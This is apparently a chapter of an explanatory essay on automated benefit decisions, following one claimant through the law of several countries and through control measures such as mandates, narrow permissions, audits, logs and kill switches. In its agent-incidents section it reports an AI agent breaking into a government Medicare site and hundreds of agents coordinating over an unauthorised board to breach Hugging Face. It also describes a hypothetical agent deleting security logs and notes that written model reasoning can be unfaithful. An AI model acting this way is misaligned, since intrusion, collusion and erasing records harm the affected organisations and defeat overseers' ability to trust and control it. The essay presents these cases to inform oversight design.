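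A language model's weights don't change while it runs, so a council could argue that its model doesn't revise its own rules. That argument fails if the supplier replaces the model and the council never tests the new version. Even with a fixed model, the council has to explain a score of 41 in detail, and "good reason" is hardly a criterion it defined in advance. French law also excludes health data from decisions that rely on an algorithm alone, so a fully automatic system couldn't use Lund's hospital letter.

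### Meaningful involvement in Britain and levels of impact in Canada

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

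This wording deals with the Friday click more directly than the EU's. The official took part, but he didn't consider anyone's reason for applying late, so his involvement was probably not meaningful. The Act is less strict than EU law about such decisions. For ordinary personal data, it generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

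For health data, the UK still requires explicit consent or a stricter legal basis. Two tenants on the same Friday list could therefore have different rights. If Lund's neighbour applied late because the post office lost his form, the council could let the model decide his claim, provided it had the power to do so and gave him those safeguards. Because of Lund's hospital letter, the council would need the stricter basis to let the model decide his claim.

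Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a federal department can't escape it by calling a system advisory or by pointing to a person's involvement. The department assesses the system's likely impact and assigns it to one of four levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, where effects are usually reversible and fairly short-lived, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

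If a federal department ran Lund's scheme, it would have to judge how serious it is to lose eight weeks' rent. That depends partly on the claimant's savings, so the department has room to choose the lower level and some incentive to do so. The directive is government policy rather than an act of parliament, and it doesn't bind provinces or cities. But it requires departments to assess even systems that only recommend. Had it applied to the council, the council's system would have been assessed before any dispute about the click.

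### Is there a decision if nobody reached one?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about the more basic question of whether an official letter contains a decision if no person reached the conclusion in it.

Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72 in tax and interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest, about A$335,000. In December 2014 an officer entered details into a program that produced standard letters, and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described this as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time.

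The tax office later cancelled only a small part of the interest. The officer testified that he hadn't decided anything about the interest in 2014, hadn't expected the letter to mention it, and believed at the time that he lacked the authority to cancel so much, though in fact he had it. All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt.

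Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had reached the conclusion. They accepted that this result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but considered the circumstances unusual. They also accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

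Justice Kerr dissented. He doubted that such cases would stay unusual, and wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". He would ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. An authorised officer had dealt with Pintarich's request and sent him a letter in the ordinary way. Kerr argued that if an agency could disown such a letter by describing what its officer had privately thought, nobody could rely on official letters.

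The majority's test could help Lund, who could argue that the council hadn't yet decided her claim because nobody there had reached a conclusion about her hospital stay. But the council could use the same argument against her neighbour after he had received an award and spent it on rent. Kerr's test seems better suited to offices that automate, because it gives people a decision they can rely on or challenge. Under Kerr's test, a court could still find the decision unlawful because the wrong person made it or the reasoning was bad.

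Australia's parliament can avoid the problem by legislating, as Kerr pointed out. Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 lets computer programs make decisions that count as those of a government agency. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for federal benefits. Nobody has to look for a mental process behind a decision made under such provisions.

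### Who may decide in the United States

Under American law, whether a decision can be delegated depends partly on who receives it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agency officials may generally delegate decisions to their subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but may not delegate them to outside bodies without "affirmative evidence of authority to do so". The NEH grants case shows that a decision can be unlawful just because it was given to the wrong people.

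A language model doesn't fit either category well. It is not a subordinate official, and calling it an outside body confuses the program with the company that supplies it. An agency could argue the model is only equipment, like a calculator. That argument works for software that applies a formula, but it is harder to defend if the model chooses what counts as a good reason and nobody in the agency reviews the choice.

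For individual decisions after a hearing, the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear." The official need not sit through the testimony, and subordinates may sift and analyse it, but the official must consider the evidence. The Friday click would seem to fail this requirement. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court held that judges should not normally question officials about their mental processes. An American court would therefore tend to presume that the official had considered the claims, unless a claimant had strong evidence that he hadn't. In Australia, by contrast, the court decided the case on the officer's account of what he had been thinking.

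When agencies make general rules, courts also examine their reasoning. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the usual test to chatbots in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*. Under that test, a court should set aside a rule as arbitrary if, among other faults, the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

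He asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit for ozone. ChatGPT recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave reasons. He concludes that the agency couldn't lawfully adopt 60 on the basis of that answer. Officials would have to review the health evidence, compare the alternatives (including leaving the limit alone) and explain their choice.

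But Coglianese doesn't think the law rules out using AI for important decisions. An agency could rely on a tool it had shown to work well, as long as final responsibility "remains with the agency rather than the computer", in the words of an older court ruling he quotes. He thinks that if testing showed a tool was better than people, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary too.

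His argument more readily allows a model to decide benefit claims than to set national standards. An agency can compare the model's decisions on thousands of claims with those of experienced reviewers, but it sets only one national limit for ozone and can't measure how often the model gets such limits right. "Good reason" is harder to classify because it shares features with both kinds of decision. The council has thousands of past cases, but they record what reviewers thought, and the reviewers may disagree.

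Rulemaking also involves repetitive work that a model could do. Agencies must respond to significant public comments. There may be thousands of these, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency misses one. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that agencies first have a model summarise the comments on old rules and compare the results with their own earlier analysis. He thinks it is not yet clear whether agencies can check such summaries well enough.

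### Lessons from delegating to agencies

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* compares delegating decisions to AI with the way legislatures already delegate them to expert agencies. Congress and the courts often lack an agency's expertise, and the agency may pursue aims that Congress didn't intend. American administrative law therefore limits what Congress can delegate and sets procedures that let outsiders check work they couldn't do themselves.

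Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. If the same rules applied to a model, a legislature would have to describe what the model should achieve, and an official could not treat a vague clause about efficiency as permission to automate a major policy. An instruction to allow claims with "a good reason" might well meet the first requirement, since American courts have accepted very broad principles, but it would still leave the model to decide what happens to people like Lund.

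Agencies must also give the true reasons for their actions, not plausible ones they thought of afterwards. This is difficult for a language model, which can explain why it gave Lund 41 in a convincing paragraph that has little to do with how it arrived at the number. The paper suggests that research into models' internal workings, and monitoring of their written reasoning, could eventually give people more insight into models than they have into human officials. That is possible, but an office would need evidence that the methods worked on its own system before treating the explanation as the true reason.

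The analogy is also limited when it comes to accountability, because a model has no career to protect. A legislature can summon an agency's head, cut the agency's budget or replace its leaders, and officials may change their behaviour because they expect this. The paper calls its analysis preliminary. In its example of setting risk thresholds for AI, it suggests that an accountable person might still need to accept or reject the final proposal.

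### The Friday click under each test

The table shows how these tests apply to Lund's refusal, assuming that no special law authorises the model to decide and that the relevant authority in each country runs the same scheme.

| Legal test | Did the official make the decision? | What follows for Lund |
|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" automated, or others draw strongly on the score | Probably not | The refusal is unlawful |
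| Germany: issued "entirely" by automatic means | Arguably yes, since he had to click | The German limits may not apply, but the EU's do |
| France: an algorithm as the exclusive basis | Doubtful | If not, the use of her health data is enough to make it unlawful |
| UK: "meaningful human involvement" | Probably not | The refusal is unlawful because of the health data; her neighbour's may be lawful |
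| Canada: "assists or replaces" judgment | The directive applies either way | At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision |
| Australia, majority: a mental process and its expression | Perhaps not | The authority may not have decided her claim yet |
| Australia, Kerr: what the world would understand | Yes | She has a decision to challenge |
| US: the one who decides must hear | A court would tend to presume so | She needs strong evidence that he ignored her file |

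Several of these answers are uncertain because the courts haven't yet ruled on bulk approval of language-model scores. The entries for Germany and the EU can both be right because the legal tests differ. A national rule on fully automatic acts may not apply if an official clicks to approve the decision, while the EU's test depends on the score's influence on the decision.

The council could satisfy most of the tests by having the official read the files. Reading 80 claims a week at 12 minutes each would take him 16 hours. If the council can't spare that time, it needs a law that lets the model decide, or fewer claims that require judgement.

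### What a legislature would have to enact

A law authorising a model to decide late claims would need to settle five points, not just permit the council to "use technology".

1. **Whose decision it is.** The law should make the program's output count as the decision of a named authority. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already lets the minister's benefit decisions be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". That provision covers the minister, so a local council would need its own.
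2. **Which decisions it covers.** The law should list them, and specify whether the program may exercise discretion or only apply fixed conditions. Section 35a is an ordinary German statute, so parliament could make an exception to it, though the constitution would still apply. A French parliament can't simply vote away the Constitutional Council's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules.
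3. **Which safeguards apply.** In the EU, the CJEU requires an authorising law to include appropriate statistical methods, measures to reduce and correct errors, data security and protection against discrimination. People must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. No national law can set aside the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and using only the data that the purpose requires.
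4. **Whether the program may use health data.** An EU country would have to identify a substantial public interest, keep the use proportionate to it and add specific protections. "Processing claims faster" would be a weak justification if the office could get most of the benefit by having a caseworker read the medical letters.
5. **Who approves changes.** The law should require the authority to test and approve each new version of the model and its instructions. Otherwise parliament would be authorising one system and claimants could be dealing with another.

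A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by making part of the judgement itself, for example by enacting that a stay in hospital is always a good reason for the weeks it covers. A model could read the dates from the letter, and ordinary code could compare them with the late weeks. The law could then let the system allow a claim in full if the dates covered every late week, and require an official to decide all other claims.

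Such a law would still authorise automated decisions and would need the safeguards above, but the system could never refuse anyone. Lund's letter covers seven of her eight weeks, so her claim would go to a caseworker. He would have to decide whether she had a good reason for the remaining week, and he could ask her what happened when she got home.

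## Keeping control of a system that decides

A council that is legally allowed to automate a decision still needs a way to control the system that makes it. Suppose the legislature goes further than a rule about hospital dates and lets Maria Lund's council use its model to decide every late claim, including refusals. About 80 decisions a week would then take effect before anyone at the council had read the file. The council would need another way to make sure it can defend those decisions, and to find out quickly when it can't.

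### What control means when nobody approves each case

Much of the thinking about this comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone who pushes a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but may have neither the information nor the options to influence it. They propose two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet:

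- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record doesn't prove tracking. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

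The council's model could have a similar fault. If nearly every past claimant who enclosed a hospital letter had been an in-patient, a model that allowed any claim with a hospital letterhead would score well. The council can check for this by changing one fact at a time. The decision should change if the council replaces Lund's seven-week stay with a one-hour appointment, but not if it replaces only her name.

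The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They could be the legislature's, the council's or the caseworker's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about this. They also accept that a system under full human control can serve bad ends. If the council is short of money and instructs the model to refuse all doubtful claims, the model responds to the council's reasons but not to the purpose of the law. An auditor therefore has to decide which reasons matter before testing whether the model responds to them, and for a public benefit the obvious source is the statute.

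Tracing doesn't require anyone to act at the moment of decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a benefits manager who tested the model properly in March could be responsible for a refusal it issues overnight in June.

Following a procedure isn't enough to keep control of a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting rules before launching it. They agree that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that commanders could judge everything the procedure would require them to, from the robustness of the software to the training of its operators. A manager who signs a supplier's checklist without understanding it is in the same position.

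The tracing condition concerns a system's capabilities and effects, so it may be possible to meet even though nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches its answers. A manager can learn from tests how often a model misreads a discharge date without knowing why it does so. That knowledge extends only to the kinds of case in the tests, so a manager can understand a system with one narrow task much better than a general assistant.

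### Why supervising is harder than deciding

Having someone watch the system works badly as a safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

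A company usually automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, yet it then asks the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator must also take over after months without practice when something goes wrong, which is when the work requires the most skill. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

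In the council, the model would handle the easy claims and leave caseworkers the ones with contradictory letters and disputed dates. The present staff could manage because they have handled thousands of ordinary claims. Bainbridge worried that later generations of operators would lack such experience, and the same would be true of caseworkers who joined after the council introduced the model.

A council's benefits office can often correct a wrong decision a few days later without lasting harm, whereas a chemical plant can fail within seconds. The council therefore doesn't need someone to watch the system constantly. It can set limits in advance, hold some decisions back and check a sample afterwards.

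### Limits to set in advance

Governments disagree about how much an agent should do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Lund's claim would probably not qualify, because the file contains a hospital letter. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is more permissive. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats continuous human oversight of every step as impractical at scale and focuses on choosing which steps a person should oversee.

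The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), a group of officials from several countries, writes in *Governing with agentic AI* that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. A council that goes beyond the cyber agencies' advice should therefore record its reasons. It should also consider the agencies' suggestion to simplify or abolish a process before automating it. If most late claims were only a few days late, for instance, the council could ask the legislature to stop requiring a reason for short delays.

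The first measure is **a written mandate** that specifies which decisions the system may make, under which law, with which model version, and until what date. It also names the person accountable for the results. Australia's standard for government agents, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, requires agencies to assign accountability to a human even when an agent decides autonomously over many steps. A mandate is easy to write but will sometimes be inconvenient. For example, a manager who wants to use the same model to pursue overpayments has to have that approved as a new use.

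**Narrow permissions** make the mandate effective. The council's system might be allowed to open only the file for the claim it is handling and to award up to eight weeks' rent, but not to change bank details. IMDA advises organisations to build such limits into the surrounding software, because a model may not follow a written instruction. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on adopting AI, adds in *Australia's AI plan needs an authority test for agents* (2026) that permissions should expire, so that an agent that needed a login for twenty minutes doesn't still have it weeks later.

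The cyber agencies illustrate the danger with an invented organisation that gives a purchasing agent wide access to email, contracts and payments to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the records as a trusted agent's normal work. Narrow permissions do create friction, because staff will have to request changes as the work changes, and an agent that can't look something up will refer more claims to people.

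GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services, introduced coding agents in stages. According to IMDA, GovTech first gave them to its own staff in October 2025, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging during that trial, then began extending the agents to developers in other agencies. A council could similarly let a system decide awards first, and add refusals only after auditing the awards.

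Some **cases must go to a person**. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. It describes a software company, Dayos, that sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests alone, proposes solutions to another 30% for an engineer to approve, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Resetting a password is easier to undo than refusing someone help with rent, so the council should expect to refer a larger share of its cases to staff.

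The council might refer any claim where the documents conflict, where the landlord has threatened eviction, or where the claimant asks for a person. Ordinary software should apply these rules wherever possible, since a model may fail to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Referral can use up most of the savings. If 30% of 4,000 late claims go to caseworkers, they have 1,200 to decide. These are the difficult claims, and at half an hour each, instead of the old average of 12 minutes, they would take 600 hours. That is three quarters of the 800 hours the council spent before it automated anything.

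**A delay before a decision becomes final** gives people time to find mistakes. The council could pay awards immediately but hold a refusal for 14 days after sending Lund the proposed decision and the reasons. She knows about her week of recovery at home, and she has more reason than any official to look for an error. The delay would protect her much less if only an official could object.

Software can use the same fortnight to look for unusual patterns. If the model normally refuses about 24 of the 80 claims in a week and then refuses 44, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the council can hold the whole batch while someone investigates. The drawback is that people whose refusals were correct wait longer for a final answer. The delay also does little to protect someone who doesn't open the letter or is too ill to reply.

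### Logs that someone can use

**Complete logs** let the council reconstruct a decision. For each claim, the council should store the documents the model received, the version of the model and its instructions, every tool the model used, its output, and what changed as a result. An auditor could then check a year later whether Lund's hospital letter reached the model, and could rerun the claim with the letter included.

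The agent must not be able to alter these records. The cyber agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an agent with broad access deletes security logs because a user without the proper authority hid that request in a routine one. IMDA advises organisations to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, to help explain a decision. Singapore's IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. The council can keep it as a clue, but will learn more by changing one fact in the file and running the claim again.

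A log of every late claim is cheap to store, but it contains a large amount of health and income data that the council must protect and eventually delete. Agents also produce far more records than staff can read, so the council needs automatic alerts for the most important events, such as an attempt to open a file outside the claim.

### What 149 clean cases can show

Random audits show how often the system is wrong, including in cases that nobody complains about. Someone other than the supplier picks a random sample of decided claims, and an experienced caseworker decides each one again without seeing the model's answer.

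Suppose that the caseworker finds no errors in 149 claims. If the model were wrong on 2% of all claims, each claim in the sample would have a 98% chance of being right, and the chance of getting 149 right in a row would be:

0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049

So if the error rate were 2% or higher, fewer than one audit in twenty would come out clean. That is what it means to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. With 148 claims the chance is slightly above 5%, which is why the sample needs 149. To rule out an error rate of *p*, the number of clean cases *n* must satisfy:

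*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

This is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, so halving the error rate that the council wants to rule out doubles the work.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Caseworker time at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 12 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 60 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 120 hours |

If caseworkers already decide a random 5% of late claims to stay in practice, those 200 or so claims could serve as this sample, and comparing the model's answers with the caseworkers' decisions would take almost no extra work.

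An error rate just below 2% would still mean nearly 80 wrong decisions a year. The test is also strict, because a model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting through the audit without an error. One error in the sample of 149 therefore doesn't show that the rate is too high, but the council can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3.1%. It would have needed a sample of 236 claims to allow for one error and still rule out a rate of 2%. The council must choose the sample size before it starts, because an auditor who keeps adding claims until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

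The calculation also assumes that the caseworker is right. This is reasonable for the dates on a hospital letter but may not be for what counts as "a good reason", so a second caseworker should look at the disagreements before anyone counts them as the model's errors.

An audit that finds no errors can still miss errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 claims include a hospital letter in a foreign language, and the model gets all 40 wrong. The overall error rate is 1%. A random sample of 149 claims would include one or two of these on average, but has about a 22% chance of including none. The council could then correctly report an error rate below 2%, even though everyone in that group had received a wrong decision.

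To protect small groups, the council has to sample them separately. It could read all 40 foreign-language files in eight hours. For larger groups, it would need to read 149 claims from each to have the same confidence about each one, so five groups would take 745 claims and about 150 hours. The council also has to know which groups to check. Appeals can help identify some, but people who struggle with the language or are too ill to write are less likely to appeal.

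An audit's results also stop applying when the supplier changes the model. Suppose the council draws its 149 claims evenly over a year, and the supplier replaces the model at the start of October. Only about 37 of the claims then come from the new model. If all 37 are right, the council can be 95% confident only that the new model's error rate is below 7.8%. IMDA lists model updates and tool changes among the events that should trigger a review, and the council should restart its count after each such change.

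### Stopping the system and taking over

When an audit or an alert reveals a serious fault, the council needs a way to stop the system. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches, a way to return to the last safe state, and careful removal of agents no longer in use, which may still have access to records. At least one person on duty should be able to stop the system without asking permission.

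The council has to decide in advance what stopping the system means. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight needs stabilising instead. The council needs both approaches, because new late claims can wait a few days but tenants who already receive housing benefit need their next payment on time. Stopping the system should therefore halt new decisions but let existing payments continue.

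IMDA also recommends denying an agent's action by default if the approval process fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable. In a benefits office, denying the action must mean that the agent does nothing. If someone set it up to refuse the claim instead, Lund would lose her rent money because a supervisor was absent.

Stopping the system doesn't undo the decisions it has made. If a faulty update arrived on 1 October and the council stops the system on the 20th, someone must use the logs to find every claim decided in between and reopen those affected. Each stop also creates a backlog, which may make a manager reluctant to stop the system. Practising helps with both problems. The council could switch the system off for a day twice a year and measure how long staff take to find the open claims and start deciding them.

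That requires **staff who can take over**. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. The council's random 5% of claims serves the same purpose, and new recruits should decide some of them under supervision. IMDA warns that agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that new staff train on, so that after a few years an organisation may have nobody who can do the work by hand.

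### What the agent incidents of 2026 imply

A public body can face risks from agents even if it uses none. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

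OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

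Both organisations lost time. OpenAI evidently had records of what its agent had done, but took nearly eight weeks to identify the breach in them and another four to report it. Services Australia had a channel for warnings but checked it once a day. A public body can have someone watch that channel at all hours and decide in advance who must hear about a serious warning. It can also require its suppliers to review their logs often enough to discover incidents promptly, and to report them within a fixed time of discovery. It has no such contract with a company whose agent enters its systems without permission, so legislation would have to require that company to report incidents.

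A second incident shows the limits of testing agents one at a time. Tsipursky summarises an investigation that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published in August 2026. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some joined even though they had identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

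An agent therefore needs narrow permissions even when its assignment is harmless. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had correctly identified the limits of their tasks. The Hugging Face attack is also a reason for a public body that runs several agents to restrict which of them can exchange messages, and to test them together.

These incidents don't show how often a council's agent would misbehave. Tsipursky, who wants governments to adopt AI faster, argues that the risk depends heavily on how much access and authority an agent has. A program that can read one claim and fill in one field can do far less damage than an agent with open access to the internet. But the council has to enforce those limits in its own software rather than rely on the model to follow them.

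### When the supplier withdraws the model

A council can control its own software and still lose access to the model it depends on. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Lawfare reported in October. The models became available again on 1 July. A foreign government that had built a service on one of them would have had no say in the order, and perhaps no claim against Anthropic for obeying it.

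This kind of dependence is easy to overlook when a government builds its own tools. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) describes several that the British government developed in-house, including Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If that model became unavailable, officials could read the responses themselves and publish their analysis late. A delay would do more harm in a service that decides benefit claims, because people need the money for rent.

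The council could switch to another supplier's model, but that would be a different system. The old audit results wouldn't apply to it, and the law might require someone to approve it first. The council can prepare by testing a second model in advance on the claims its caseworkers have decided for the audit. Since those decisions exist, the main extra work is running the model and checking its mistakes. The council should choose a second supplier in another country if it can, because a single government's order could affect two American companies at once.

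The council could instead download a model's weights and run it on its own machines, as the researchers did with Llama in the Canadian child welfare study. A supplier can't easily withdraw such a model or change it without warning. But the council has to pay for the hardware and for people who can keep it secure, and the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones. A weaker model may well be good enough for reading dates from a hospital letter.

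Some software switches to another model automatically when the first is unavailable. This keeps the service running, but the council might not discover for weeks that an untested model was deciding claims. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" applies here. If the approved model is unavailable, the system should stop making new decisions and alert someone.

Caseworkers would then have to decide the claims. During the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable, Lund's council would have received about 210 late claims, or 42 hours of work at 12 minutes each. One experienced caseworker could do that in a little over a week. A national agency with a hundred times as many claims would have needed about 40 full-time caseworkers for the whole period. It could hardly have recruited and trained them in 19 days, so it would have to keep them on staff and subtract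 their cost from any savings from automation.

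## Who answers for the decision and how people can contest it

Limits and audits prevent some wrong decisions, but not all. If the council wrongly refuses Maria Lund's eighth week, somebody has to explain why, and she needs a way to get the decision changed.

The council is accountable in Bovens's sense only if a forum such as a tribunal can question and judge it, and if it may then face consequences. Publishing its model's instructions online makes the council transparent but not accountable, because nobody can yet make it answer questions about them. Consulting tenants before buying the model isn't accountability either, since accountability comes after the council has acted.

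The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. In many countries an ombudsman can only expose a mistake and suggest a remedy, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

A language model can produce an explanation and answer a tribunal's questions, but it can't face consequences. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), an article about people who ask chatbots for personal advice, points out that a model accumulates no history of its own. If a tribunal criticised a model, it would still handle the next claim the same way unless somebody had changed it.

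A developer might well improve the model by training it on the tribunal's criticism. But people also change their behavior because they expect consequences. A minister who knows parliament will ask about a policy may change it beforehand. And since people have to do the retraining, the tribunal needs to address its criticism to them anyway.

### Is a named official enough?

A common solution is to name one person who is responsible for each decision. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the accountability principle, a specific person must answer for each decision that a model contributed to and can't pass that responsibility to the model.

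A named official on the refusal letter gives Lund someone to write to, and an official who may have to defend a refusal has a reason to read the file first. But the name doesn't show who caused a mistake. Suppose the model overlooked Lund's hospital letter. The supplier trained the model, a manager wrote its instructions, another official tested it only on files without medical letters, councillors cut the time for each case, and the caseworker clicked "approve".

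Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to what they did. Holding the whole organisation responsible serves Lund best, because a tribunal can order the council to pay her without working out whose fault it was. Judging people by their own contribution is the fairest way to assign blame, but it takes much longer. Bovens thinks blaming any member for the conduct of all is hard to justify except in small bodies such as cabinets.

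A council can combine these approaches by settling in advance who answers for what.

| Who answers | For what | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council | The refusal | Lund, before a tribunal | It pays her the missing rent |
| The manager who approved the system | The instructions and the tests | Auditors and councillors | Loss of the post |
| The caseworker | What she could have found in the time she had | Her manager | Retraining or discipline |
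| The supplier | Defects and unannounced changes | The council, under the contract | Damages or loss of the contract |
| The councillors | The choice to automate, and the budget | Voters | Defeat at the next election |

Fourie and colleagues recognise that naming an accountable person isn't enough, and write that accountability becomes possible only where control and rigour are already in place. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) specify in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that accountable people need the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend the system.

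### When the nearest employee takes the blame

An official who is responsible for a decision but has no power over it may become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

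The operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started it and had kept the reactor running, and the control room, as designed, gave misleading information.

An operator can be at fault and still get more than their fair share of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, which had given her the job of watching a car drive itself, a task that people do badly even when they try hard.

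The caseworker who has 40 seconds for each recommendation is in a similar position. If the council disciplines her for missing the hospital letter but doesn't change her workload, the next caseworker will miss one too. An auditor can check for this by comparing the people the council disciplined for the model's mistakes with the people who could have prevented them.

### When nobody could have foreseen the mistake

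The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems can create a "responsibility gap". In Bertina and Shakeri's summary, such systems are so unpredictable and opaque that it becomes hard to hold their designers or operators fully responsible for a particular outcome.

Suppose the council tests its model carefully on 500 old claims. Later a claimant explains in a letter that he was caring for his dying father, and adds, "I know I should have dealt with this sooner." The model treats the apology as an admission that he had no good reason and refuses his claim. The council had not thought to test the model on apologies, and no one had read the letter.

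It would be unfair to punish the manager for failing to predict this error. But she could predict that the model would make some errors, and the council chose to use it anyway. Amer and colleagues prove that for some rules about a model's output, no filter can block everything forbidden while letting through everything permitted. They argue that people who know a safeguard is imperfect are still responsible for managing the risk.

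The gap is therefore mostly about blame, and the claimant can still have a remedy. The council can owe him his rent even if every official acted reasonably, just as an employer may have to pay for damage that a careful employee caused. Having to compensate people even when no one is at fault also gives the council a financial reason to look for errors that nobody has yet imagined.

### When officials hide behind the system

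Officials can also use a system to avoid giving reasons. Philosophers call it "agency laundering" when someone who is responsible for a decision lets a technology appear to have made it, and so discourages others from demanding an explanation. In the NEH grants case, for example, the government argued that ChatGPT had classified the grants.

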